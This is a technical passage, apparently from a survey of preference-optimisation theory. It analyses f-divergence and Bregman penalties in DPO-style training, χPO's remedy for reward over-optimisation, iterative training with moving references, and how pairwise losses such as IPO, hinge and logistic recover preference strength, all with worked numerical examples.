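The differences are modest at β = 1 for the first three rows and very large at β = 0.1. Under reverse KL, a response's probability falls exponentially as its reward drops below the best. Under forward KL, it falls only in inverse proportion to the shortfall, so the worst response keeps a fortieth of the probability. This is why forward KL is called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". Whether mass-covering is desirable depends on what A is, because it produces some variety among good answers but also regularly produces bad ones.

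The Jensen–Shannon row stands out because the strength of the penalty at a given β depends on the divergence. When the ratio u is close to 1, the penalty on a response is roughly β · f″(1) · (u − 1)²/2 times its reference probability. f″(1) is 1 for both KLs and for alpha, ½ for Jensen–Shannon as defined here, and 2 for chi-squared. With β = 2, the Jensen–Shannon target becomes (0.187, 0.244, 0.569), which is much closer to the others. Comparing divergences at the same β therefore partly measures differences in penalty strength.

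Long responses also magnify the differences between divergences, because the ratio of a whole text's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model can easily reach e^5. At that ratio, the implicit reward rises at a rate of β per unit of log ratio under reverse KL, 0.007β under forward KL, and almost 300β under chi-squared. At e^−5, forward KL has the highest rate of the three, 148β.

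### Where chi-squared breaks down

At β = 1 the chi-squared target gives every response positive probability, and f-DPO's formula works without trouble. As long as the target is interior, it has a simple form:

u(y) = 1 + (r(x, y) − r̄)/(2β),

where r̄ is the average reward under the reference policy, here 0.7. A's ratio is 1 − 0.35/β, which stays positive only while β is above 0.35.

With β = 0.25, the formula would give A a ratio of −0.4, so A gets probability 0 in the target, as it did under the squared distance. The target is (0, 0.36, 0.64). The table shows that it satisfies the optimality condition with λ = 0.9.

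| Response | Reward | Target | Ratio | β · f′(ratio) | Multiplier μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0 |

The implied gap between C and A is 1.1 − (−0.5) = 1.6, but the true gap is 2. The missing 0.4 is A's multiplier, which f-DPO leaves out. For Bregman penalties, Zhou and colleagues add the same kind of correction to the reward. The target policy therefore predicts that people choose C over A 83% of the time and B over A 65% of the time, but the true rates are 88% and 73%.

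Training instead returns a policy that depends on how often each pair is compared. If all pairs are compared equally often, the logistic loss is lowest at about (0, 0.364, 0.636), which is very close to the target. But if 90% of the comparisons are between A and B, and each of the other pairs makes up 5%, the minimum moves to (0, 0.514, 0.486), and the model prefers B to C even though C is better. No policy can match all three gaps, so the minimum is a compromise that favours the most common pair. More data in the same proportions would not help. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes the same dependence in DPO itself, with an example in which exactly minimising the DPO loss on unlimited comparisons can give the desired result or the opposite one, depending on how often each pair occurs. In that example, the obstacle is that the model is too limited to express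 the rewards. With chi-squared, it is that probabilities cannot be negative, so a larger model would not help.

Total variation fails more completely. Its slope takes only two values away from u = 1, so the implicit rewards of two responses can only differ by β or be equal. With β = 1.5, the target in the example is (0, 0.3, 0.7). Moving A's probability to C raises the expected reward by 2 per unit and the penalty by 1.5, while moving B's raises the reward by only 1. The target shows which rewards lie within 1.5 of the best, but not how far apart they are.

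### χPO adds KL back

There are still good reasons to want a chi-squared penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) addresses *over-optimisation*, in which a model gets worse as training goes on because it exploits errors in the estimated reward. These errors are largest for responses that the data hardly cover, and KL does little to keep the policy away from such responses.

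To illustrate the weakness, suppose every response is equally good, but one response, D, has a reference probability of one in a million and won its only comparison by luck. Its estimated reward is 2, and every other response's is 0. With β = 0.1, the KL target multiplies D's weight by e^20, about 485 million, so D ends up with 99.8% of the probability.

A short inequality explains why chi-squared is the natural remedy. Let e(y) be the error in the estimated reward. Its average size under the new policy equals the average of u · abs(e) under the reference policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

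E_π[abs(e)] ≤ √C(π) · √(E_ref[e²]), where C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

If the comparisons come from the reference policy, the data can make the second factor small. The first factor, √C(π), measures how far that accuracy carries over to π. C(π) equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, if the divergence is defined with the ½ that Huang and colleagues put in front of (u − 1)². In the case of D, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only 0.002, but √C is 998 for the KL target. Their product, 1.996, is almost exactly the policy's error.

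The difficulty is that pure chi-squared clips probabilities to zero. Huang and colleagues get round it by adding the two penalties together:

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, so f′(u) = u + log u.

When the ratio u is large, the linear term in u + log u dominates and the penalty behaves like chi-squared. As u approaches zero, the logarithm dominates and falls to minus infinity, so the target is interior and the f-DPO derivation holds. The resulting method, χPO, replaces each log ratio in DPO's loss with u + log u. It also clips the difference of implicit rewards to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward.

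For the running example, the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.25 corresponds to β = 0.5 in this notation. The χPO target at this value is (0.173, 0.345, 0.482), and both implied gaps are exactly 1. This target differs greatly from the chi-squared target of (0, 0.36, 0.64) because the added KL term has a large effect at this scale. A much smaller weight on the KL term would still keep the probabilities positive. Huang and colleagues note that the term matters to their analysis only because it makes the DPO-like formula possible.

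For D, the ratio u under χPO at β = 0.1 satisfies u + log u = 21, so u is about 18 and D gets 0.0018% of the probability instead of 99.8%. In general, the largest ratio under χPO's target grows like 1 + R/β, while under KL's it grows like e^(R/β).

### What χPO's guarantee says

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy, n the number of comparisons, and π̂ the policy that χPO returns. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and β chosen suitably for a rival policy π′,

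J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ constant · V · e^(2R) · √(C(π′) · log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the model class, and V bounds the difference in implicit reward between any two responses. The bound depends on coverage only through C(π′), so the trained policy is competitive with any policy π′ that the reference policy covers reasonably well, even if the reference policy covers all the others poorly. Known bounds for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, which for a language model may be covered very badly.

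Before β is tuned, the bound has two further terms that depend on it. One is β · C(π′), the reward given up by staying near the reference policy. The other is proportional to 1/(βn) and comes from fitting errors in the estimated reward. A smaller β reduces the first term and increases the second. DPO faces a worse version of this tradeoff because it needs a much larger β to limit the probability of rare responses. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which χPO's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than 1/log n whatever β is. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many comparisons with χPO, whereas with DPO the number has to be squared, for example from a thousand to a million.

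The theorem describes how errors scale, but it is not suited to choosing a sample size, because the number of comparisons it requires grows with e^(4R), which is about 485 million for rewards between 0 and 5. The best β depends on C(π′), which the developer does not know, and choosing β without knowing it replaces C(π′) in the bound with its square. The theorem also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the model class contains the χPO target.

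A more troublesome assumption is that both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy. C(π) compares the trained policy with π_ref, so it measures the coverage of the data only if π_ref generated them. This assumption fails when developers reuse published comparisons. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that χPO can then fail in much the same way as DPO. In their first example, the initial model gives three responses equal probability, and the data cover the best one well and a poor one hardly at all. The poor response wins a comparison by chance, which happens 27% of the time even if its reward is lower by 1. Because the initial model gives it the same probability as the others, the penalty does not stop training from favouring it. For β up to ⅓, there is at least a 10% chance that χPO's policy falls short of the best in its class by more than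 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. In a second example, the initial model is already the best in its class, and training on an unlucky comparison makes it worse. They say that this does not contradict the guarantee, whose assumption about the data they consider restrictive.

The mismatch can also make χPO too cautious. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports a small simulation in which the best action has little probability under the reference policy. χPO treats the high estimate of that action's reward as unreliable and chooses a worse action that the reference policy favours. In the invented case above, χPO would cap D's ratio at about 18 even if ten thousand comparisons showed that D was excellent.

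### The exact condition for an interior target

Adding KL is sufficient for an interior target, and Pipano and colleagues worked out what is necessary. They call f *DPO-inducing* if substituting any optimal policy into the Bradley–Terry model gives the f-DPO loss. For a function that is continuous, has a continuous derivative at every positive ratio, and has a slope that tends to some limit (finite or infinite) at zero, they prove that

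f is DPO-inducing if and only if f′(u) → −∞ as u → 0.

Their general theorem covers functions f whose slope has no limit at zero. If f(0) is infinite, as it is for forward KL, f is DPO-inducing, because any policy that gives a response zero probability has an infinite penalty. If f(0) is finite, [f(u) − f(0)]/u must be unbounded below near zero.

The condition is sufficient by the same argument as before, which moves a small amount of probability to an excluded response and does not use convexity. Proving that the condition is necessary requires a case where the formula fails. If the average slope near zero stays above some fixed number, the gain from readmitting an excluded response is limited, and a large enough reward for one response makes it optimal to put all the probability on that response. Pipano and colleagues construct such a case for a uniform reference policy.

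The condition is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every reward, every reference policy and every β. Chi-squared fails it, yet at β = 1 it gave an interior target and correct gaps in the running example. Pipano and colleagues overstate the consequence when they say that the optimisation problem becomes intractable if the condition fails. The chi-squared target is the reference policy times 1 + (r − c)/(2β), with negative values set to zero and c chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. Only the shortcut of training directly on comparisons is lost. A developer with an explicit reward model can still aim for the target by reinforcement learning, and Huang and colleagues analyse a method of that kind.

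### When the loss has more than one minimum

Dropping convexity opens up functions that Wang and colleagues' theorem excludes. Pipano and colleagues pick one of them for a new method, SquaredPO, partly because they expect it to limit the fall in the probability of observed responses:

f(u) = ½(log u)², so f′(u) = log(u)/u.

SquaredPO's implicit reward is (β/u) · log u, which is DPO's log ratio with the coefficient β/u in place of β, so the coefficient shrinks as the ratio u grows. The slope of f falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so SquaredPO is DPO-inducing and its targets are interior.

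This shows that an optimal policy matches the preferences. Training also requires the converse, that a policy which matches the preferences is optimal. When f′ is strictly increasing, the converse follows from the earlier argument about probabilities adding up to one. But log(u)/u increases only until u = e, where it reaches 1/e ≈ 0.368, and then falls towards zero. It is about 0.300 at both u = 1.63 and u = 5.94, for example.

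Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The policies (0.243, 0.163, 0.594) and (0.243, 0.594, 0.163) then both imply that B and C have practically the same reward, which differs from A's by 4.22β. No number of comparisons can distinguish these policies, even though the first produces C almost four times as often as B and the second does the reverse.

Pipano and colleagues do not address this problem in the appendix to their paper. Their proofs start from an optimal policy and derive the loss. They assume that f′ is invertible only when describing the solutions of a related problem, where the penalty covers only the responses in the data, and there they also assume that f is convex.

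The example generalises to any continuous f′ that takes the same value at two different ratios. If two responses have equal, small reference probabilities, one policy can give them those ratios and another can swap the ratios, and both policies fit the same preferences. To rule this out for every reference policy, f′ must never repeat a value. Since f′ starts from minus infinity, it must then be strictly increasing, which makes f strictly convex. Pipano and colleagues prove that deriving the loss does not require convexity, but convexity is necessary for the loss to always determine the policy. The argument for necessity is a calculation from their formula, not a result in the paper.

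Rare responses make the ambiguity much worse, and almost any particular text is rare. Suppose there are only two responses, and the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 0.1%. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.3, people choose it 57% of the time. Three policies match that rate exactly:

| Probability of the better response | Its ratio | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.163% | 1.63 | 0.0004 |
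| 0.618% | 6.18 | 0.0002 |
| 19.8% | 198 | 0.0213 |

All three minimise the expected loss, but only the last is the target, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty. The first is a local maximum of reward minus penalty, and the middle one is a local minimum. Under KL, the target would give the response a probability of 0.135%. The jump is so large under SquaredPO's objective because the penalty on a rare response is its reference probability times ½(log u)², which grows very slowly with u.

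Training that starts at the reference policy and takes small steps would reach 0.163% and stop there, because the loss can go no lower. The resulting policy does not solve the objective from which the loss was derived, although a developer may well prefer it to a 198-fold increase for a slight advantage.

At the β of 0.01 that Pipano and colleagues used in their experiments, the peak at 1/e limits the implicit reward of a preferred response to 0.01/e, or about 0.004, however much training raises its probability. To express a reward gap of 1, the policy has to cut the rejected response to about 3.4% of its reference probability. The preferred response contributes almost nothing to the gap, so the comparison provides very little information about how probable that response should be.

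## What the choice of divergence changes over several rounds of training

Developers often train a model on preferences over several rounds. After each round, they sample new responses from the trained model, collect comparisons of them, and train again. The policy from one round usually becomes the reference policy for the next. Zhou and colleagues base their case for a proper divergence on this situation, arguing that the policy from one round should be the best starting point for the next, whatever rewards the next round brings.

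### A condition that every divergence meets

They write the penalty as the regret of some function Q(π, π′), where π is the trained policy and π′ is the reference. They require Q to be lowest at π′ = π for every π. They say this amounts to requiring Q to be proper, and conclude that the penalty must be a Bregman divergence.

The condition is too weak for that conclusion, because every divergence is lowest when its two arguments agree. Forward KL, chi-squared, total variation and the square of KL all meet the condition. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (Bec, Le Corre and Garivier, 2026) uses the square of KL as an example of a function that has the same minimisers as KL but is not a Bregman divergence. Savage's form of the loss, L(p, q) = Σ p_i · ℓ_i(q), which is linear in p, singles out Bregman divergences. Zhou and colleagues define properness without linearity and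 introduce Savage's form separately, but their theorem depends on that form.

This linearity has a direct use in repeated training. If R is the regret of a loss in Savage's form, then for any two reference policies q and q′,

R(π, q) − R(π, q′) = Σ_i π_i · [ℓ_i(q) − ℓ_i(q′)].

The right-hand side is the average, under π, of a fixed number for each response, which is also how rewards enter the objective. Replacing the reference policy therefore has the same effect as changing the rewards when the penalty is a Bregman divergence. This does not hold for chi-squared, because the difference contains squared probabilities, which no change in the rewards can reproduce.

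### When rounds add up

Suppose the rewards are r₁ in the first round and r₂ in the second, and both optimal policies are interior. If g_i are the slopes of a fixed generator, the two policies satisfy

r₁(y_i) = λ₁ + β · [g_i(π₁) − g_i(π_ref)],

r₂(y_i) = λ₂ + β · [g_i(π₂) − g_i(π₁)].

Adding the two lines cancels g_i(π₁) and leaves the condition for a single round with reward r₁ + r₂, so the final policy depends only on the total reward. Training on half the reward twice gives the same policy as training on all of it once, the order of the rounds doesn't matter, and training on a reward and then on its negative restores the original reference policy.

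In the running example, the reference policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Under KL with β = 1, one round with halved rewards gives (0.325, 0.322, 0.353). A second such round, starting from that policy, gives (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), which is DPO's target for a single round with the full rewards. Under the squared distance with β = 5, two rounds with halved rewards give (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) and then (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which is also that divergence's target for a single round with the full rewards.

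The repeated step is mirror descent, an old optimisation method. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) applies it to reinforcement learning, with a Bregman divergence from the previous policy as the penalty. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) writes the method in a dual form that adds each step to a running total.

The cancellation fails if a policy gives any response zero probability. With the squared distance and β = 0.5, one full round gives (0, 0.05, 0.95). If the next round reverses every reward, each response's total reward is zero, but the policy ends at (0.975, 0.025, 0) instead of returning to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The first round could not push A's probability below zero, so the second starts from a policy that does not fully reflect how low A's reward was.

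For smooth, strictly convex penalties, the argument also runs backwards, which repairs the case for Bregman divergences. Let s_i(π, q) be the slope of the penalty with respect to π_i when q is the reference. If interior rounds always add up, then, apart from constants that all responses share,

s_i(π₂, π₀) = s_i(π₂, π₁) + s_i(π₁, π₀).

Fixing π₀ at some policy a gives s_i(π₂, π₁) = s_i(π₂, a) − s_i(π₁, a). The slope is the difference between one function's values at two policies, so the penalty is the Bregman divergence whose generator is the penalty relative to a. A developer who wants the result to depend only on the total reward therefore needs a Bregman divergence, although this is a stronger requirement than a good starting point.

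### KL is the only f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence

The same convex function can generate both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence. *On Bregman Distances and Divergences of Probability Measures* (Stummer and Vajda, 2009) gives the example of (t − 1)², which generates the squared distance Σ(p_i − q_i)² as a Bregman divergence and chi-squared, Σ(p_i − q_i)²/q_i, as an f-divergence. With t log t, both constructions produce KL.

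No other f-divergence is also a Bregman divergence. The proof is short if the generator is a sum of terms with one probability each. Let g be the slope of one term. If the Bregman divergence equals an f-divergence, their slopes must agree up to a shared constant, so

g(π_i) − g(π_ref,i) − f′(π_i/π_ref,i)

has the same value for every response. With three or more responses, one can hold the first response's two probabilities still while varying the second's, so this value never changes. Hence g(x) − g(y) depends only on the ratio x/y, and we can call it F(x/y). Going from y to ty and then to sty shows that F(st) = F(s) + F(t). Only a multiple of the logarithm does this, so both divergences are multiples of KL.

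Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, prove the result for every Bregman divergence and for any number of outcomes, including two, which was an exception in the theorem about separable losses. They set all but two probabilities to zero, give one remaining outcome the probabilities xq and q under the two distributions, and let q shrink. The ratio of the other outcome's two probabilities then approaches 1, so only the rare outcome affects the limit, and dividing the factor x into equal smaller factors again leads to the logarithm. They credit the first such result, for five or more outcomes, to Csiszár in 1991, and the case of three or more to a 2007 paper and Amari's 2009 paper.

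The cancellation between rounds does not carry over to forward KL, although forward KL is a Bregman divergence with the two policies swapped. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) shows that it is also a Bregman divergence in the usual order if the probabilities are replaced by their logarithms. The cancellation still fails in that case because the average reward is linear in the probabilities, not in their logarithms.

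Bregman divergences other than KL can depend on how outcomes are grouped. Stummer and Vajda compare (½, ¼, ¼) with (1, 0, 0), whose squared distance is 0.375. Merging the last two outcomes raises it to 0.5, although merging only discards information. An f-divergence never rises when outcomes are merged. Grouping also matters for text, because one answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose answer C's probability goes from 0.2 to 0.3, and we then count C as two equally likely wordings. C's contribution to the squared distance falls from 0.01 to 0.005, while its contribution to chi-squared stays at 0.05. Jiao and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, KL is the only Bregman divergence that this kind of split never changes. Leaving KL therefore means giving up either rounds that add up or a penalty that doesn't depend on how wordings are counted.

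### Two half rounds under forward KL

Developers don't set the reward directly in DPO-style training, but doubling β has the same effect on the target as halving the reward. A developer could therefore replace one round at β with two rounds at 2β, using the result of the first as the reference for the second. Under forward KL, each round multiplies a response's probability by 1/(λ − r/β), where r is the reward for that round, β is the value used in that round, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the running example, the first round at 2β gives (0.328, 0.292, 0.380) and the second gives (0.195, 0.247, 0.558), whereas a single round at β gives (0.212, 0.222, 0.566).

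If we use forward KL's formula and the original reference to compute rewards from the two-round policy, the reward gap between B and A is 1.35 instead of 1. That gap implies that people choose B over A 79% of the time, when the true rate is 73%.

Splitting the training into more rounds changes the result more. In each column of this table, the total reward and β are fixed, and only the number of equal rounds varies.

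| Rounds under forward KL | Final policy, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) | 0.025 |
| 2 | (0.195, 0.247, 0.558) | 0.0045 |
| 4 | (0.187, 0.268, 0.545) | 0.0005 |
| Limit of many rounds | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 5 × 10^−9 |

The last row is the ordinary KL target. When the training consists of N small rounds, each round keeps the ratio u close to 1, where f′(u) is nearly a straight line with slope f″(1). The round then multiplies a response's probability by about

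1 + (r − r̄)/(N · β · f″(1)),

where r̄ is the current average reward. The product of many such factors tends to an exponential, as under KL. The same calculation applies to any f with a continuous, positive second derivative near 1, so with enough small rounds, every such f-divergence leads to the KL target with β · f″(1) in place of β. Zhou and colleagues point to the same closeness when they note that chi-squared is a second-order approximation of KL.

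Forward KL's mass-covering effect, which may be the reason for choosing it, weakens over several rounds. At β = 0.1, four rounds leave the worst response with probability 1/2000 instead of 1/40, and with more rounds the protection eventually disappears. Under chi-squared with β = 1, the number of rounds affects which response is most probable. One round gives (0.325, 0.345, 0.330), which favours B, and two half rounds give (0.325, 0.334, 0.341), which favours C. The squared distance keeps the same target for any number of rounds, as long as every response keeps positive probability.

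### Keeping the first reference in the generator

With only one reference policy, this problem cannot arise, because an f-divergence from a fixed π_ref *is* a Bregman divergence. Its generator is

φ(π) = Σ_i π_ref,i · f(π_i/π_ref,i).

At π = π_ref, all the slopes equal f′(1) and φ is zero, so the tangent is flat over probability distributions and the gap between φ and the tangent is the f-divergence. Stummer and Vajda generalise this to the *scaled Bregman distance*, which divides both distributions by a third one before comparing them. If the third distribution is the reference policy, the result is an f-divergence.

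For one round, any f-divergence with a smooth f is the regret of a proper loss that depends on the reference probabilities. For chi-squared, that loss is a Brier score with each squared error divided by the reference probability of that outcome. Changing the reference between rounds changes the loss's generator, which is why the rounds are no longer additive.

A developer can avoid this by keeping the first generator. In the second round, the implicit reward becomes

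β · [f′(π/π_ref) − f′(π₁/π_ref)],

where π_ref is still the original reference and π₁ is the policy from the first round. Under forward KL, two half rounds now end at the same policy as one full round. The cost is that each comparison takes six log-probabilities instead of four, since all three policies have to score both responses.

Huang and colleagues use such a penalty in an iterative version of χPO, designed for preferences that no reward function can explain. They first fit a model of how often one response beats another. In each round, a response's reward is its estimated margin over responses from the current policy. One part of the penalty keeps the new policy close to the original reference, and another keeps it close to the current policy. Both parts apply χPO's function u + log u to ratios with the original reference in the denominator.

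### How current methods update the reference

Recent methods mostly keep KL and change the reference model between rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) says that each round typically uses the previous round's policy as its reference, and warns that errors from noisy preferences then carry over into the next objective. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe features found inside neural networks, runs two rounds of DPO. The first round uses the fine-tuned model as its reference. The resulting model is both the reference for the second round and the source of its new comparisons. *LegalDrill* (2026) instead describes several rounds of online DPO using a loss with a fixed reference model.

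Even under KL, a moving reference and a fixed one lead to different targets. New comparisons usually express the same human preferences again, so with a moving reference each round adds the full reward, and T rounds at β have the same target as one round at β/T. In the running example, ten rounds at β = 1 give C more than 99.99% of the probability, whereas with a fixed reference C stays at 52.9% however often the developer repeats the training.

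*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) combines a KL penalty for moving away from the initial policy with one for moving away from the current policy. For a fixed reward, its updates converge to the one-round KL target, with the weight of the first penalty as β. The number of rounds affects only how close the policy gets to that target.

Even when the rounds add up, training may not converge, because the rewards may depend on the path training takes. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies iterative DPO with one parameter for how closely the reference follows the current policy and another for how much of the data comes from that policy. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no Bradley–Terry reward fits their preferences, so the reward that DPO infers changes with the responses sampled, and the policy can cycle without converging.

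Experiments on repeated training have not yet tested the effect of the choice of divergence. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO. But the iterative version also generates fresh responses and uses a separate preference model to pick the best and worst of them, so the gain may not come from updating the reference model.

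*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) comes closer, testing whether repeated training amplifies the traits of a language model with 4 billion parameters. In one set-up, each cycle uses the previous cycle's model as both its starting point and its reference, while in the other, each cycle uses the initial model for both. In the second set-up, the two traits reported, a "lucky" persona and misanthropy, did not grow stronger. Comparing the set-ups can't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the reference, because both change together, and it doesn't test the choice of divergence, because both set-ups use KL.

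No published work seems to have measured path dependence under a divergence other than KL. A direct test would be to train one model for a single round at β and another for two rounds at 2β on the same comparisons, using the first round's model as the second round's reference. Running the test with KL first would show how much the two models differ because of imperfect training alone. A larger difference under forward KL would then suggest that the divergence accounts for the excess.

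## Which pairwise losses recover the strength of a preference

A designer can also keep the KL divergence and DPO's implicit reward, and change only the loss on each comparison. This doesn't change the target policy for a given reward, but it may change the reward that training infers from people's choices.

Let h be the gap in implicit reward between two responses, B and A. With KL, h is β times the difference between their log ratios. Suppose the loss is ψ(−h) when people choose B, where ψ is an increasing function, so a wider gap in B's favour lowers the loss. When people choose A, the gap counts with the opposite sign and the loss is ψ(h). If people prefer B with probability p, the expected loss is

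p · ψ(−h) + (1 − p) · ψ(h).

For a smooth ψ, its slope is zero where

p · ψ′(−h) = (1 − p) · ψ′(h).

The left side measures how strongly B's wins widen the gap, and the right side measures how strongly A's wins narrow it.

### What one pair reveals

For DPO's logistic loss, ψ(z) = log(1 + e^z) and ψ′(z) = σ(z). The condition becomes σ(h)/σ(−h) = p/(1 − p). The left side equals e^h, so

h = log[p/(1 − p)],

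the log-odds of the preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is exactly the gap in true reward.

The exponential loss recovers half the log-odds. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the gaps still add up correctly, and the only effect is to double β. In the running example with β = 1, the exponential loss has the target (0.325, 0.322, 0.353), which is DPO's target at β = 2. A developer who wants DPO's original target can halve β.

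IPO's squared loss is lowest when the gap in log ratios is 1/(2τ), where τ is its penalty weight. With β = 2τ it is (h − 1)², up to a constant factor. The expected loss is

p · (h − 1)² + (1 − p) · (h + 1)² = [h − (2p − 1)]² + a constant,

so the minimum is at h = 2p − 1. The recovered gap is a straight-line function of the probability and never exceeds 1.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss from support vector machines, max(0, 1 − h). If people prefer B with probability p, the expected loss between h = −1 and h = 1 is 1 − (2p − 1)h, which falls as h increases if p is above one half. Beyond h = 1, B's wins add nothing to the loss, while A's wins add more as h increases. The minimum is therefore at h = 1 whether people prefer B 51% or 99% of the time.

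The loss of RRHF, a method that ranks responses, recovers even less. It is max(0, −h), a hinge without a margin, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a limit of the Matushita loss. If A and B both win some of the time, every nonzero gap has a positive expected loss, so the minimum is at h = 0. The loss identifies the better response only when the same response wins every time, as when a fixed scoring model does the ranking, and then every gap with the right sign has the same loss.

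The table shows the recovered gap for three preference rates. The Savage loss is the square of the probability the model gives to the rejected response.

| Loss when B wins | Recovered gap | p = 73.1% | p = 88.1% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−h)) | log-odds | 1 | 2 | 4.60 |
| Savage, σ(−h)² | log-odds | 1 | 2 | 4.60 |
| Exponential, e^(−h) | half the log-odds | 0.5 | 1 | 2.30 |
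| Squared, (h − 1)² | 2p − 1 | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.980 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − h) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking, max(0, −h) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparisons among several responses let the hinge loss recover some information about preference strength, but not reliably. If A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and every pair is equally common, minimising the hinge loss gives the true gaps of 1 between neighbours and 2 between A and C. However, it gives the same gaps for rewards of 0, 3 and 6. With rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the minimum isn't unique. The fitted gap between A and C is 1, but B can lie anywhere between them, including level with either.

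When no set of rewards explains people's choices, minimising the expected logistic loss still finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to those choices in average KL divergence. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the true choice probabilities to the predicted ones, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. If the choices do follow a Bradley–Terry model, training recovers their probabilities exactly. The exponential and Savage losses measure closeness differently, so they generally select a different model when the choices don't follow Bradley–Terry.

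### Why IPO's gaps cannot all hold

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO because the log-odds have no upper limit. If people always prefer B to A, the log-odds are infinite, and DPO's minimum gives A no probability however large β is. Small samples make this a practical problem. If people prefer B 80% of the time and the data contain three independent judgements of the pair, B wins all three 51% of the time. The observed rate is then 100%, and nothing in the DPO loss stops the gap from growing.

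Their remedy starts from a general objective. It maximises the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) minus τ times the KL divergence, where y comes from the trained policy and y′ from a fixed distribution μ. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is the RLHF objective. IPO instead takes Ψ to be the identity, so a response's reward is its average win rate against μ:

w(y) = E[p(y ≻ y′)], with y′ drawn from μ.

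Since w lies between 0 and 1, the penalty still constrains the policy even if people are unanimous. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/τ).

In the running example, people choose B over A and C over B 73.1% of the time, and C over A 88.1% of the time. Taken separately, the squared losses for these pairs have their minima at implicit reward gaps of 0.462, 0.462 and 0.762. No policy can match all three, because a policy gives each response a single implicit reward, so the gap between C and A must equal the sum of the other two, which is 0.924.

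*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for such clashes. The *curl* of a triangle of responses is the sum of the ideal gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A. One score per response can reproduce all the gaps if and only if every triangle has zero curl. In this example, the curl is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the logistic loss under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.162 for the squared loss. A larger model cannot remove this nonzero curl, because it comes from the ideal gaps themselves.

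The squared loss therefore settles on a compromise. Write s(y) for the implicit reward of y, and suppose that both responses in each comparison come independently from μ. Setting the slope with respect to s(y) to zero gives

s(y) − (the average of s under μ) = the average of 2p(y ≻ y′) − 1 = 2w(y) − 1.

Hence s(y) − s(y′) = 2[w(y) − w(y′)]. Dividing by β = 2τ gives a log-ratio gap of [w(y) − w(y′)]/τ, which is the gap in IPO's optimal policy. So the squared loss recovers IPO's target, even though it misses the minimum for each separate pair. As with DPO, the solution is unique only if the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce.

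That target depends on μ, as the running example shows.

| Distribution of compared responses (A, B, C) | Gap, B − A | Gap, C − B | Gap, C − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.816 |
| Reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.430 | 0.381 | 0.810 |
| Mostly A (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.454 | 0.316 | 0.770 |

The true rewards are equally spaced in every row. When most opponents are A, both B and C usually win, so their average win rates are closer together. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a higher reward always means a higher average win rate, so the implicit rewards stay in the right order. However, their spacing partly reflects how the developer chose the comparisons. The logistic loss recovers gaps of 1, 1 and 2 in all three rows.

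Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that their practical loss and their theoretical one differ only by a constant, assuming independent sampling. Many datasets break this assumption, for instance by pairing the best of several responses with the worst. If the data compare only A with B and B with C, the two pairs don't conflict, and the squared loss fits a gap of 0.462 to each. The gap between A and C is then 0.924, which is larger than the gap in any row of the table.

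### DPO also uses average win rates

The same calculation for DPO reveals a similarity between the two methods. With independent sampling, the slope of the expected logistic loss is zero when, for every response y,

the average of σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = w(y).

So DPO fits the scores that reproduce each response's average win rate, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The left side increases with s(y), so DPO and IPO rank responses in the same order of implicit reward, but with different gaps between them.

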